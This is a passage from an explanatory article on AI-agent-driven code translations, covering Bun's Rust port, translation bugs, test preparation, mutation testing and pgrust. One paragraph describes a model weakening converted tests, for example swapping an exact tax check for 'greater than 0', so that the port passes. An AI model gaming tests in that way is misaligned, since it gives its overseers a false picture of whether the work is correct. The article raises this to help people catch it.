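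In one case, the new Rust code called a library to close a connection to another process. The library closes the connection slightly later and then frees the connection's memory itself. But the Rust code held that memory in a variable that would disappear at once, so Rust would have freed it automatically before the library had finished with it. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The rewrite was meant to remove exactly this kind of bug, but the code compiled without an error. A reviewer noticed the problem, and the fixer stopped Rust from freeing the memory.

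When a mistake kept coming back, Sumner changed the process that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. In Anthropic's version of the method, the engineer adds a sentence to the porting guide and has the agents translate the affected files again. This makes sense when 1,448 files follow the same rules, because correcting one file doesn't fix the others. But a mistaken rule also spreads to every file, and the reviewers may not notice it, since part of their job is to check that the code follows the rules.

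A second reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, both will miss only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$. If they always miss the same bugs, 20% will still get through. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between. They may look in different places, but they were trained on the same data, so if the model is wrong about a feature of Rust, the implementer and both reviewers are likely to make the same mistake.

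Sumner's list of known regressions, which had reached 19 by July, fits this worry. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, and a reviewer comparing the two versions would be inclined to approve such code. Reviewers who see only the changed code can also miss faults that depend on code elsewhere or on how the program is built.

It is hard to tell how much the reviewers contributed overall. Sumner shows three of the "many" bugs they caught, but he gives no total and did not try the same translation without them. The compiler and the test suite would have caught some of those bugs anyway. I would put more weight on those two checks, because they do not share the model's misunderstandings. A reviewer running on another company's model might also be more useful than a second copy of Claude, but the Bun rewrite did not test that.

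### One engineer and $165,000

Up to the merge, the agents' work would have cost an outside customer about $165,000, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. Intel's IDEAS translated Git without tests for roughly 2 cents a line. The programs and models differed, and Bun's price also includes all the repairs the agents made until the whole test suite passed.

The project translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, which is also faster than Galen Hunt's target of a million lines per engineer per month. But that target doesn't count the work after translation. Bun's first stable release in Rust came 14 weeks after the merge, and the $165,000 does not cover the work done in that time.

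For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' output for problems and had Claude adjust the instructions. He did not read all of the million or so lines the agents added, but he compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were actually running and tried a number of commands himself.

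He was also unusually well prepared, because he had written the first version of Bun, which began as his line-by-line translation of another tool from Go to Zig. Gergely concludes that anyone copying the method needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Many owners of legacy code have neither such an engineer nor such a test suite.

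### A port without a ready-made test suite

Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, had no such suite when he moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript. He moved it because each release of the Python tool took about 30 minutes to build for every platform, at roughly eight minutes each. The same compilation now takes about two seconds.

Krieger wanted a redesign, so his rulebook was a design document instead of a list of matching patterns. He would have learned little from a trial on three files, because the new files would not correspond to the old ones. He had reviewing agents attack the design and then ran the whole migration. He revised the rules and the workflow, discarded the code and ran the migration again, keeping only the output of the third run, which was 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Anthropic reports that the port took a weekend and that its main part used 27 million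 tokens, the small pieces of text that companies count when charging for models. Bun's agents wrote 690 million tokens and read far more.

The two projects also used the compiler differently. Krieger's agents ran the TypeScript compiler after every change because it can check code in seconds. Krieger gave much of the translation to Claude Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model. Anthropic advises saving the largest model for reviewing and writing rules.

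To check behaviour, Krieger had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. He treated every difference as a bug. An agent worked on each failing scenario until all seven passed. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran them four nights in a row, fixing what broke each time. These tests turned up small annoyances that the seven scenarios had missed.

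Seven scenarios are far weaker evidence than Bun's suite, and the same family of models wrote both the code and the later tests. The comparison with the Python version helps, because the Python version's output does not depend on a model's opinion. But this level of checking suits an internal tool better than a payroll system, because the tool's users can report problems to colleagues. Anthropic also sells the product that Krieger used, and its guide describes only two of the ten migrations its developers had done in the previous month.

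Other companies have attempted ports on this scale. Stephen Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (September 2026) describes GitHub's port of its AI assistant's runtime, which came to about 800,000 lines of Rust.

### Bun since the merge

The Rust version was widely used before its official release. Anthropic put it into Claude Code, its coding agent, on 17 June. According to Sumner, Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux and "barely anyone noticed" any other change. In July, the programmer Simon Willison examined his own copy and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, which had not yet had a stable release, and the names of Rust source files (Willison, 2026).

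The stable release took longer than Sumner had promised. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who had used Bun since 2022, collected Sumner's announcements, starting with a missed release date of 7 July. Piirainen also counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. In the previous month, Bun's own bot had made about 15,800 commits, more than twice as many as the entire port had taken, while Sumner had made 790. Much of this work probably went into new features, but the commit counts show how little of the code people were now writing themselves.

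Version 1.4 of Bun came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. These figures cover everything since version 1.3.0, including work on the Zig version, so they do not measure the benefit of Rust.

Sumner tested for memory leaks by building the same project 2,000 times. By the end, the last Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB. He credits Rust's automatic clean-up with fixing several leaks. He says his team had earlier tried to fix the leak in this test in Zig, but gave up because they could not be confident the fix was right.

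Critics doubt that the language was the main problem. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley (2026), blames the quality of Bun's code, and Piirainen suggests that the same effort could have gone into improving the Zig version. Nobody has tried that, so the leak test cannot separate the effect of Rust from that of several months of intensive repairs.

Later releases have continued to fix many bugs. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), released on 4 September, fixed 202 issues but introduced two regressions. One made some programs fail to load and the other wasted memory. *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) fixed both the next day. Both regressions first appeared in 1.4.1, so they came from later development and not from the original translation.

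By November the latest version of Bun was 1.4.4. In *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, Allam (2026) announced that his company, Trigger.dev, would let customers run their programs on this version without Node.js alongside. He says it includes fixes from Bun's October security advisories. The two he names concern a decompression library and a compromised security certificate, and neither is evidence of a translation error.

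Some users had to change their own code. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's record of upgrading two small tools, describes four things that stopped working. For example, Bun 1.4 rejected a loosely written settings file that the old version had accepted. The developer fixed all four with small edits. The official release notes list deliberate incompatibilities, so the four failures are not necessarily mistakes in the port. Bun 1.4 was rewritten in a new language and also added many features, so a user whose program breaks cannot easily tell whether the rewrite or a new feature is responsible.

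Bun's developers have since ported another large program, Microsoft's TypeScript type checker, which finds certain errors in code before it runs. The new version passes all 51,210 official tests, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that such tests "aren't enough" for something this complex. His team therefore ran the old and new checkers on 72 open-source projects they had deliberately misconfigured, and required every error message to match in file, line, column and error code.

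## Where the new program behaves differently

Most of Bun's 19 known regressions came from code that looks alike in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Sumner explains four of them in detail, and his team has fixed all 19. Similar mistakes occur in translations between other languages.

### Four regressions in Bun

Many programs contain internal checks that stop them if something has gone wrong. Zig writes such a check with `assert`, and the agents translated it to the closest-looking thing in Rust. In simplified form, the two lines were:

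```zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
```

```rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs the code inside the brackets. Rust keeps `debug_assert!` in debug builds, which developers use for testing, but removes it and everything inside its brackets from release builds, which users get. Here the brackets contained a call to `insert_stale`, which adds a file to the records that Bun's development server uses to update a web page while a programmer edits it. Debug builds worked, but release builds lacked the call, which broke live updating for some projects that use React, a popular library for building web pages.

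The second regression concerned UTF-16, which stores text in two-byte units. Bun's Zig code divided the number of bytes by two and ignored any remainder. The Rust library function that replaced it treats an odd number of bytes as an error and panics, which stops the program. Text with a stray byte at the end, which the old Bun could read, therefore crashed the new one. The fix is to round the length down to an even number before calling the function.

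The third was the undersized table mentioned earlier. Bun keeps long filenames in a list that continues in overflow blocks when it fills up. Each block held 2,048 names in Zig, but an agent wrote 64 in the Rust version, with a comment calling it a stand-in. Sumner's figures fit a first list of 8,192 names followed by 4,095 blocks:

$$8192 + 4095 \times 2048 = 8{,}394{,}752$$

$$8192 + 4095 \times 64 = 270{,}272$$

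Real projects exceeded the lower limit. This also exposed an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, which went one position past the end of the table of blocks. On macOS and Linux, Sumner's team had compiled the Zig version without checks on array positions, so it would have written into neighbouring memory. Rust's release builds keep those checks, so the new version crashed instead.

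In the fourth case, the rewrite reversed the order of two steps. Bun's messages contain markers such as `<r>`, which it converts into colour codes for the terminal. The Zig compiler converted the markers in the message template before Bun filled in details such as a package name. The Rust function instead searched the whole finished message for markers. In one command, the package name is a clickable link, and the code that closes a link ends in a backslash. That backslash now came directly before the final `<r>`, so the function misread the marker and printed an r, and users saw `oxfmtr` instead of `oxfmt`.

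These 19 were only the regressions that somebody had noticed. *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (Sumner, 2026) is a set of changes from early June, three weeks after the complete test suite had passed. In it, agents worked through 2,327 notes that the port had left in the code about unfinished or doubtful points. More than half were out of date, but about 495 led to a correction or to a check that the agents had put off. One function that should have opened a web address did not, and various Windows errors were all reported as "Unexpected".

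### Whole numbers, fractions and money

Even simple arithmetic can give different results in different languages. Adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit number, gives −2,147,483,648 in Java. Python gives 2,147,483,648, because its integers have no upper limit. In Rust, a debug build stops with an error, while a release build wraps around to the negative number by default. Farrukh and colleagues examined Rust translations of C programs with overflow bugs and found that the bugs often remained.

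The storage size of a number can also change during a calculation. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, ran the published output of eleven translation systems alongside the original programs and found 160 defects. One C function packs four one-byte numbers into a larger number by shifting each to its own position. C widens the numbers before shifting them. The Rust version shifted them without widening them first, using an operation that treats a shift of 8, 16 or 24 bits on a one-byte number as no shift. Given 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C function returns 775,475,992, while the Rust function adds the unshifted numbers and returns 337.

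Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, point to differences in how languages handle remainders and rounding. A calendar program might number the weekdays from 0 to 6 and step back from day 0 with `-1 % 7`. Python gives 6, the right day, but C and Java give −1, which is not a valid weekday number. Python's `round(2.5)` gives 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, whereas the usual functions in C and Java give 3.

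COBOL follows yet another rule. A COBOL field has a fixed number of decimal places, and the program cuts off any extra digits unless the programmer has written the word `ROUNDED`. Suppose a bank pays 1.75 percent interest on a balance of 100.50:

$$100.50 \times 0.0175 = 1.75875$$

With two decimal places, COBOL stores 1.75. A translation that rounds to the nearest cent stores 1.76, which looks more accurate but is not what the old system paid. The two methods agree when the discarded part is less than half a cent, and otherwise differ by one cent. If the discarded parts are evenly spread, about half of all postings will differ, so the average difference is half a cent. Over a million postings, this comes to:

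$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005 = 5{,}000$$

No customer is likely to notice a missing or extra cent, but an accountant comparing the two ledgers would find them about 5,000 apart.

A new program that copies the old truncation can still get amounts wrong if it stores money as binary floating-point numbers. In Python, `0.29 * 100` gives 28.999999999999996, and cutting off the decimals turns 29 cents into 28. The new program needs a decimal number type as well as the old rounding rule.

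Even a mathematical check can miss the problem. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL into Python and tries to prove that the two versions agree. It represents amounts as exact fractions and does not model truncation or the `ROUNDED` instruction, so it could accept either version of the interest calculation. Language models have also been trained on less COBOL than code in more common languages. According to *SEDCoT* (2026), the features they often fail to carry over include COBOL's decimal arithmetic and the starting values it gives variables, which appear nowhere in the program.

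### Text, library functions and order

The word "café" has four characters but usually takes up five bytes. C's standard length function counts bytes and Python's counts characters, so a check that the word fits into a four-byte field fails in C and passes in Python. A C program will process any bytes it receives, but Rust's ordinary text type accepts only valid UTF-8, the most common text format today. Old files often contain text in other formats, so a Rust translation can work on every modern test file and crash on an older customer record.

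Some translated programs corrupt data without crashing. In a Rust version of the compression program bzip2, Hassnain found that every input byte of 128 or more became 255. Plain English text uses only lower values, so testing with it would not reveal the error.

Reading a number from text also causes trouble. C's usual functions for reading a whole number skip leading spaces and read "3.14" as 3. Rust's standard function rejects both kinds of input. The stricter behaviour may be better for a new program, but the replacement will seem broken to a user whose old input files contain stray spaces.

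Library functions with similar names can take different arguments. *RulER* (2025) gives the example of Java's `substring` and C++'s `substr`. The second argument is the end position in Java but the length in C++. With the arguments 2 and 5 on the string "translation", `substring` returns "ans" and `substr` returns "ansla".

A translated function may also do a slightly different job. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C++ function that accepts an identifier only if it consists of two capital letters and four digits. StarCoder2-15B, a fairly small model, translated it into Java using a function that looks for this pattern anywhere in the text. The Java version accepts AB1234, as it should, but it also accepts XAB12345, an error that a test with only valid identifiers would not reveal.

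Farrukh and colleagues found a loop that GPT-4o had turned into one that never runs:

```c
for (i = num_keys; i > insertion_point; i--) { ... }
```

```rust
for i in (num_keys..insertion_point).rev() { ... }
```

The C loop counts down from `num_keys`, moving existing entries in an index to make room for a new one. To count down in Rust, a range has to start with the smaller number and then be reversed with `rev`. The Rust version put `num_keys` first, so when `num_keys` is 1 and `insertion_point` is 0, the range is `1..0`, which is empty. The loop moved nothing and left a gap in the index, and the program crashed only later, when a search reached the gap.

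The order of results can change even if every result is right. A Python dictionary lists its entries in the order the program added them, but Rust's standard equivalent uses an arbitrary order that can vary from one run to the next. If an old Python program lists customers in the order a clerk entered them, a direct translation into Rust may shuffle the list.

The order of steps within a single operation matters too. During Bun's June audit, a fix exposed code that moved a server's settings into a new object and then read the server's identifier from the old one, where it was now empty. As a result, Bun crashed when a program started its second server in a certain mode.

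### Errors, threads and resources

When a C program asks for memory and none is left, the request returns an empty address called NULL. The program can check for NULL and perhaps save the user's work before stopping. In Rust, the usual way of creating a list stops the program immediately if memory runs out. Kim and colleagues trace two of the three wrong translations they found to this difference. They note that some owners of the code may not mind, because memory rarely runs out and the Rust version is written the way a Rust programmer would write it.

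C programs also use NULL to mean a value is missing. Hassnain describes a C library for reading comma-separated files that can distinguish `a,,b`, where the middle value is missing, from `a,"",b`, where it is empty text. GPT-4o's translation treated the two as the same. In a medical database, this could turn "nobody recorded an allergy" into "the allergy field is blank", which another program might handle differently.

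The agents working on Bun's audit found a counter for which the Zig code specified an atomic increment and the Rust version did not use one. An atomic increment reads and writes the counter in a single step. Without it, if two threads, which are parts of a program running at the same time, each add 1 to a counter that stands at 7, both may read the 7 before either writes its answer. Both then write 8, and the program loses a count. The mistake would be hard to find by testing, since the program gives the right answer unless the timing is unlucky.

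Scientific programs often split a calculation across thousands of threads. *Kaizen* (2026) reports that language-model translations of such programs had errors that depended on the input and that the developers' fixed tests did not catch. Even a new program without mistakes may add up the threads' results in a different order, which can change the last digits of the total.

A new program can also fail a test because it uses less memory. One of Bun's tests supplies a settings file with 25,000 nested tables and expects an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to track function calls. The Rust version needed less stack and read the file successfully, so the test failed.

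A translation into a slower language can give the right output but take too long. Rabbi and colleagues found correct Python translations that failed tests because the testers had kept time limits set for faster C++ programs. They treat this as the testers' mistake, but the same slowness would be a real fault in a program that has to meet a nightly deadline.

### Which mistakes newer models still make

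Researchers have been classifying translation errors since the early language models. For *Lost in Translation*, eight people examined 1,748 failed translations by GPT-4 across 31 pairs of programming languages. More recently, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 570 failed translations of single functions and 150 of classes, which group several functions with the data they share.

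| Type of error | Single functions | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the new language | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Types, names and interfaces | 49.4% | 70.7% |
| Crash while running | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| Wrong logic | 27.5% | 19.3% |

Most errors in the second row were functions whose inputs or results had the wrong type for the code that called them. A compiler usually catches these, so the errors in the last row are a greater risk to the program's owner. The table probably undercounts those errors, because Fan and colleagues counted each failure only under the earliest problem they found. For example, a translation with both a type error and a logic error appears only in the second row. Many of the systems they tested were old, including GPT-3.5 and several that predate modern language models.

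As models improve, more of their failures are programs that run but do the wrong thing. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) found that stronger models made fewer syntax errors but more semantic errors. *Neural Code Translation of Legacy Code* (2026) reports that wrong output was the main cause of failure in translations from APL, a very compact language from the 1960s, to C#. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) found that three models' translations from COBOL to Java compiled about 98% of the time but passed their tests only 81% to 90% of the time.

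Failure counts can also be too high. Rabbi and colleagues inspected 150 of GPT-4o's roughly 600 failures and found that some of the programs were correct. Some of these had failed because the testers' compile command left out a mathematics library.

The best evidence about newer models comes from a set of 519 short C programs first used to test VERT, a translation system from 2024. Hassnain tested 305 of VERT's translations and found defects in 48, some of them on ordinary inputs. For instance, a function for hexagonal numbers should calculate $n(2n-1)$, which gives 15 when $n$ is 3, but the Rust version calculated $n^2$ and returned 9. Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, translate all 519 programs and found three wrong translations. Two were the memory cases described above. The third goes wrong only on text of more than two billion characters, because the variable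 that stores the length in the C program is too small. The C program copies only part of the text, while the Rust version tries to process all of it and crashes.

The two studies checked the code in different ways, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the improvement is large. The programs averaged only 13 lines, and recent agents still mishandle unusual input on somewhat longer ones. Hassnain tested 149 translations by Schesch and Ernst's system ACTOR and found defects in 36, of which 26 had passed ACTOR's tests. Of those 26, 14 differed from the C program only in how they read numbers, and nine crashed on incomplete input or text that was not valid UTF-8. The other three involved very long lines, the spelling of "not a number" and a bit shift of a negative number.

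For C and Rust at least, recent models rarely get the arithmetic of a short function wrong. They are more likely to miss a rule that the old language applied automatically, and the error appears only on input the tests do not include. In a project the size of Bun, they also leave some of the work unfinished.

### What C source code does not say

Some differences arise because the source code lacks information that the translator needs. kirancodes.me's *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* illustrates this with a function that exchanges two numbers:

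```c
void swap(int *a, int *b) {
    int tmp = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = tmp;
}
```

A C function that takes the addresses of two numbers can be given the same address twice, which programmers call aliasing. The function's code doesn't show whether any caller does this. The natural Rust version takes two references that can change the numbers, and Rust requires them to refer to different places. If the translator keeps raw pointers, every possible call still works, but the code remains unsafe. If it uses references, it has to assume that no caller passes the same address twice. It can check this in a complete program, but not for a library, because it cannot see every program that uses the library.

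Hong and Ryu pointed out that C code also doesn't specify which pointer may free a piece of memory, a property Rust programmers call ownership. Even translating a simple loop can change its behaviour. Rust's `for i in 0..10` is equivalent to C's `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` only if nothing in the loop relies on being able to change `i`. C code inside the loop can pass the address of `i` to another function, which might set it to 9 and so end the loop early. Rust takes each new value from the range, so changing `i` has no effect on the next iteration.

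The essay concludes that a C program allows more than its programmer intended. A translator that preserves everything has to write unsafe Rust, and one that writes safe Rust has to guess what the programmer meant. The essay calls the whole problem "not even wrong" and adds that Rust has no complete mathematical definition, so nobody can prove even the simple loop translation correct.

A translation into Rust can be proved correct without a mathematical definition of Rust. Kim and colleagues compile both the original program and the translation into LLVM's intermediate language, which sits between source code and machine instructions and has its own mathematical definition, and then compare the compiled versions. They proved 486 translations correct this way, including many in which the model had to guess.

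A common guess is that a C function's two arguments, an address and a number `n`, describe a list of length `n`, which Rust can pass as one slice. In Kim and colleagues' system, an agent proposes such a match, and a computer-checked proof then shows that the two functions agree on every valid list. VERT's own checker raised false alarms about 120 of the translations that Kim and colleagues proved correct. In 65 of these cases, the checker had supplied invalid input, such as a list paired with the wrong length. So a checker, like a translator, needs information about how the arguments are related. The proof still assumes that real callers pass the correct length, which somebody has to confirm from the rest of the program.

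Bun's agents had to make similar guesses about memory lifetimes. None of the four regressions that Sumner explains came from getting such a guess wrong. But after the June audit, the code still had 101 notes marking work to be done separately, many of them about memory lifetimes and which thread owns what. The agents left these for later because Sumner considered the changes too risky to make in bulk.

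## Building tests that can judge both programs

A compiler accepts many of these mistakes, so the program's owner depends on tests to find them. The same tests have to work on the old program and the new one, and most existing suites cannot do that. Programmers usually write tests in the program's own language, and many of those tests directly call internal functions that may not exist after a rewrite.

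### Tests that run on both programs

Anthropic recommends preparing the test suite before translating any code. The first step is to sort the existing tests into those that use only the program's external interface and those that depend on its internal code.

Suppose a payroll program is written in Python. One test runs the whole program on a file containing one employee's hours and checks that the payslip shows tax of 118.20. This test needs only an input file and an output file, so it also works on a Rust version. Another test calls the Python function `round_tax` with 118.204 and expects 118.20. To make this test work on both versions, somebody has to find hours and a pay rate that produce an unrounded tax of 118.204, run the whole program on them and check the payslip. For a library, a test that works on both versions can call the functions that other programs use.

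The conversion makes failures harder to trace. When a test of a single function fails, the programmer knows where to look, but a wrong payslip could come from a bug anywhere in the program. Some checks on internal functions also become impossible. If the program rejects negative salaries as soon as it reads them, no input file can test how `round_tax` handles one.

A model that converts the tests can weaken them. It might replace "tax equals 118.20" with "tax is greater than 0", which both programs will pass but which would catch almost no errors. Anthropic suggests having separate agents look for weakened assertions.

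The converted suite should then run on the old program. Any test that fails there requires behaviour the old program never had, as some of the CRUST-Bench tests do. Running the suite several times also exposes tests that pass only sometimes because they depend on the clock or the network. The old program must stay the same throughout this testing. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) mentions guidelines for rewriting biology software, under which developers should state exactly which version they compared against and should validate on real data.

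Finally, developers should run the suite on a deliberately broken copy of the old program to confirm that the tests fail. According to Anthropic, a suite that doesn't catch breakage can't be used to judge a program.

### Breaking the program on purpose

Mutation testing does this systematically. A tool makes many mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change each, and runs the tests on every one. If at least one test fails, the suite has caught the mutant.

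This function calculates a library fine in cents, at 50 cents a day up to a maximum of $10:

```python
def fine(days_late):
    if days_late <= 0:
        return 0
    return min(days_late * 50, 1000)
```

It has three tests. A book three days late should cost 150, a book returned two days early should cost 0, and a book 40 days late should cost 1,000. A tool might produce these six mutants:

| Change | Result |
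|---|---|
| `* 50` becomes `+ 50` | Caught: three days late costs 53 |
| `min` becomes `max` | Caught: three days late costs 1,000 |
| `1000` becomes `1001` | Caught: 40 days late costs 1,001 |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Caught: two days early costs 1 |
| `<= 0` becomes `<= 1` | Missed |
| `<= 0` becomes `< 0` | Missed, but the fine is the same for every input |

The last mutant isn't really broken. A book returned on time costs nothing either way, because 0 times 50 is 0. The score therefore leaves it out:

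$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{caught}}{\text{mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}} = \frac{4}{6 - 1} = 80\%$$

The fifth mutant waives the fine for the first day. A fourth test, for a book one day late, would catch it and raise the score to 100%.

Tests with a perfect score can still miss translation errors. Suppose the new version does the multiplication in a signed 16-bit number, which cannot hold more than 32,767. A book 700 days late should cost the maximum of $10, but 700 × 50 cents is 35,000, which wraps around to −30,536. The program then takes the smaller of that number and the 1,000-cent maximum, so it calculates a fee of −$305.36. All four tests still pass. The tool's small changes resemble slips in the old program, which could not have this error because Python integers don't overflow. An owner preparing for a rewrite should also plant the mistakes that translators make, such as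 a different rounding rule or an array index that is off by one.

The method is slow because the test suite has to run separately for each mutant. With a thousand mutants and a ten-minute suite, this would take one machine about a week. Someone also has to identify the equivalent mutants, and no tool can do that reliably for every program.

Some migration tools now include a version of this. Turner describes a plugin for Claude Code that plants defects in the code and checks whether the tests detect them. It then labels the rewrite "proven", "partly proven" or "not proven". "Proven" means that the comparisons ran and the tests passed, which is much weaker than a mathematical proof.

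### Bun's suite and Kelley's objection

Bun needed almost none of this preparation, because its tests are in TypeScript and never depended on Zig. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests and 1,386,826 assertions. The assertion count is probably less impressive than it looks, since an assertion inside a loop may be counted each time the loop repeats. Still, few owners of legacy code have a comparable test suite.

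Kelley, who created Zig, thinks Sumner relies too heavily on the test suite. Sumner justified the rewrite with a long list of bugs in the Zig version, all of which the suite had missed. In one, Bun crashed if a program reset a compression stream while a write was still in progress. Another wasted about 6.5 kilobytes of memory every time a program restored an encrypted connection's session. "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" Kelley asks. He sees no reason to trust it to check a million new lines that nobody has read.

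The old bugs don't show that the suite is weak, because the bugs that remain in any program are the ones its tests missed. Suppose Bun's programmers made 1,000 mistakes over the years and the tests caught 950 of them. Users would see only the other 50.

But the same arithmetic supports Kelley's conclusion. If the port introduced another 1,000 mistakes of the same kinds, the suite would miss another 50. That is roughly what happened. Users found 19 regressions, and the June audit led to about 495 corrections or added checks in code that had already passed every test. A suite checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, usually because it had gone wrong before.

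Sumner has a partial answer, because he never relied on the test suite alone and also points to the reviewing agents and Rust's compiler. Rust helps most with memory errors, which tests of a program's output easily miss, but it does not prevent a table from being the wrong size.

The two men also disagree about how carefully the Zig version had been checked. Sumner says his team ran the suite on every change with a tool that detects memory errors, and fuzzed Bun's functions around the clock. Kelley says Bun's developers told him in calls that they were not fuzzing anything. Neither has published anything that settles the question.

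Testing Bun on one company's workload is easier than testing it on every program. Prisma tested the workload of its own Compute service, found that the Rust build passed and the alternative did not, and launched on the Rust build before that build's stable release. The result is weak evidence about other companies' programs, but the test was right for Prisma, and other users can do the same without waiting for the argument over the rewrite to end.

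### pgrust and what 46,066 queries leave out

PostgreSQL is a free database program that has been in development for about 30 years. Its regression suite sends the database thousands of queries, which are requests to store or find data, and compares the answers with saved ones. The queries are in SQL, the standard database language, so the suite can test a database program written in any programming language.

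Michael Malis, who once managed very large PostgreSQL databases, and his friend Jason Seibel used this suite to build pgrust, a version of PostgreSQL in Rust, which they released in June 2026. According to the project's page, pgrust gives the expected output for more than 46,000 queries and can start from the data files of an existing PostgreSQL 18.3 database.

Ruohang Feng, who founded the PostgreSQL distribution Pigsty, checked whether pgrust's developers had made the tests easier to pass. In *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, he had Claude compare 18 of pgrust's test files with the originals. The files matched byte for byte, and all 230 entries in the main test schedule were present. He concluded that the test result, which he gives as 46,066 queries, is genuine.

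The developers' own account shows that a high test score can be a poor guide to the state of a program. malisper.me's *Postgres in Rust* describes four attempts, which cost about $100,000 in all. In the first, agents added one feature at a time, often guided by which tests still failed. After about four weeks the program passed 96% of the tests, and then progress stopped. The problem was in the planner, which works out the quickest way to answer a query. For a simple search, PostgreSQL stores the plan as one object, but the new program stored it as three. Functions that expected one kind of object therefore had to handle several, and there were dozens of such differences. Malis suspected there were more in backups and in copying data between servers, and he abandoned the program.

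The second attempt used C2Rust, which turned PostgreSQL into 5.3 million lines of unsafe Rust. The fourth attempt rewrote that code in ordinary Rust style. Both versions passed the whole test suite, even though they differed in speed and compatibility. The C2Rust version ran about as fast as PostgreSQL and could work with its extensions, while the fourth version was about eight times slower and could not work with the extensions.

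Crash recovery is another gap in the tests. When a database confirms that it has saved a payment, the payment should survive a power cut a moment later. PostgreSQL ensures this with an operation called fsync, which forces data out of memory and onto the disk. Feng found that pgrust's public test script switches fsync off. Regression tests normally do this to save time, but it means they cannot show whether data would survive a crash. Testing that requires killing the database at many different moments, restarting it, and checking that it kept every confirmed change and no half-finished ones.

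The script also runs the test files one after another, whereas PostgreSQL's own script runs them in groups of up to about 20 at once. Some faults appear only when operations overlap. If an account holds $100 and two people each try to withdraw $80, the second withdrawal should fail. When both happen at once, a faulty database may check each withdrawal against the full $100 and pay out $160. PostgreSQL has a separate set of isolation tests for such cases. malisper.me's *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests* reports that pgrust passes those as well, although Feng notes that the default test run does not include them. The isolation tests cover only selected sequences of steps, and a busy database produces many more.

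PostgreSQL also has extensions, which add features such as maps. Feng counts more than 1,600, including over 500 that people use, and says pgrust had ported twelve of the add-on modules that come with PostgreSQL. One popular extension, PostGIS, has between one and two million lines of code. A company that needs PostGIS cannot switch to pgrust, even if pgrust passes every test in the suite.

The developers have since made pgrust faster. In *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics*, malisper (2026) reports that version 0.2 is 30% faster than PostgreSQL at handling transactions and 300 times faster on a benchmark of large analytical queries. As Feng pointed out about an earlier announcement, gains of this size come from a new way of storing and processing data, not from Rust. This new design also makes pgrust less of a translation. Programmers can no longer check its query engine line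 by line against PostgreSQL's, so they must rely more on the tests.

Testing pgrust has also exposed bugs in PostgreSQL itself. Dan Luu, a programmer who knows Malis, lists several in *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*. One made calculations with money overflow, and another could give wrong results when searching structured text. PostgreSQL passes the regression suite, so the testing had evidently gone well beyond it.

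PostgreSQL's developers keep finding faults too. In August, they fixed 28 security vulnerabilities and more than 110 bugs across the supported versions, and skipped version 18.5 because it contained a regression (PostgreSQL, 2026). PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) for November warn that newly discovered bugs could have damaged indexes, and tell users not to trust their existing incremental backups. Tests accumulated over 30 years had missed bugs that could corrupt data. As a faithful copy of version 18.3, pgrust probably has some of these bugs, and somebody has to carry over each new fix.

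In *pgrust v0.4-beta*, released in October, Malis (2026) still calls the program experimental and advises users to keep the main copy of their data in ordinary PostgreSQL. He adds that pgrust may refuse a few large analytical queries to avoid running out of memory. Tests on small tables would probably not reveal this difference.

### Recording what the old program does

Many legacy systems have no test suite, but a programmer can make one by running the old program on chosen inputs and saving each output as the expected answer. Michael Feathers named these characterisation tests because they record what the program does, whether or not that is what it should do.

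An insurer might promise a discount from the age of 65 in its brochure, while its old program charges 412.00 at 64 and 65, and 379.04 at 66. The characterisation test for a 65-year-old would therefore require 412.00, despite the promised discount. If the new program charged 379.04, the test would fail, revealing a price change that would otherwise go unnoticed, and somebody could decide whether to honour the brochure.

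Choosing the inputs is harder than recording the outputs. Real customer records are a good start because they contain combinations of values that no programmer would invent, although the owner may have to disguise personal details. Ordinary records rarely fall exactly on a limit, so the tests also need values around each limit, such as ages 65 and 66. A coverage tool shows which lines of the program ran, which helps to find code the tests have missed. This is often code for leap years or for a yearly report that runs only in December. The tests must also use a fixed date, or the output will differ from one day to the next even though the program is the same.

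Characterisation tests don't explain anything. For that, somebody has to recover the business rules, the decisions about customers and money that the code carries out. The insurer's COBOL program might contain this:

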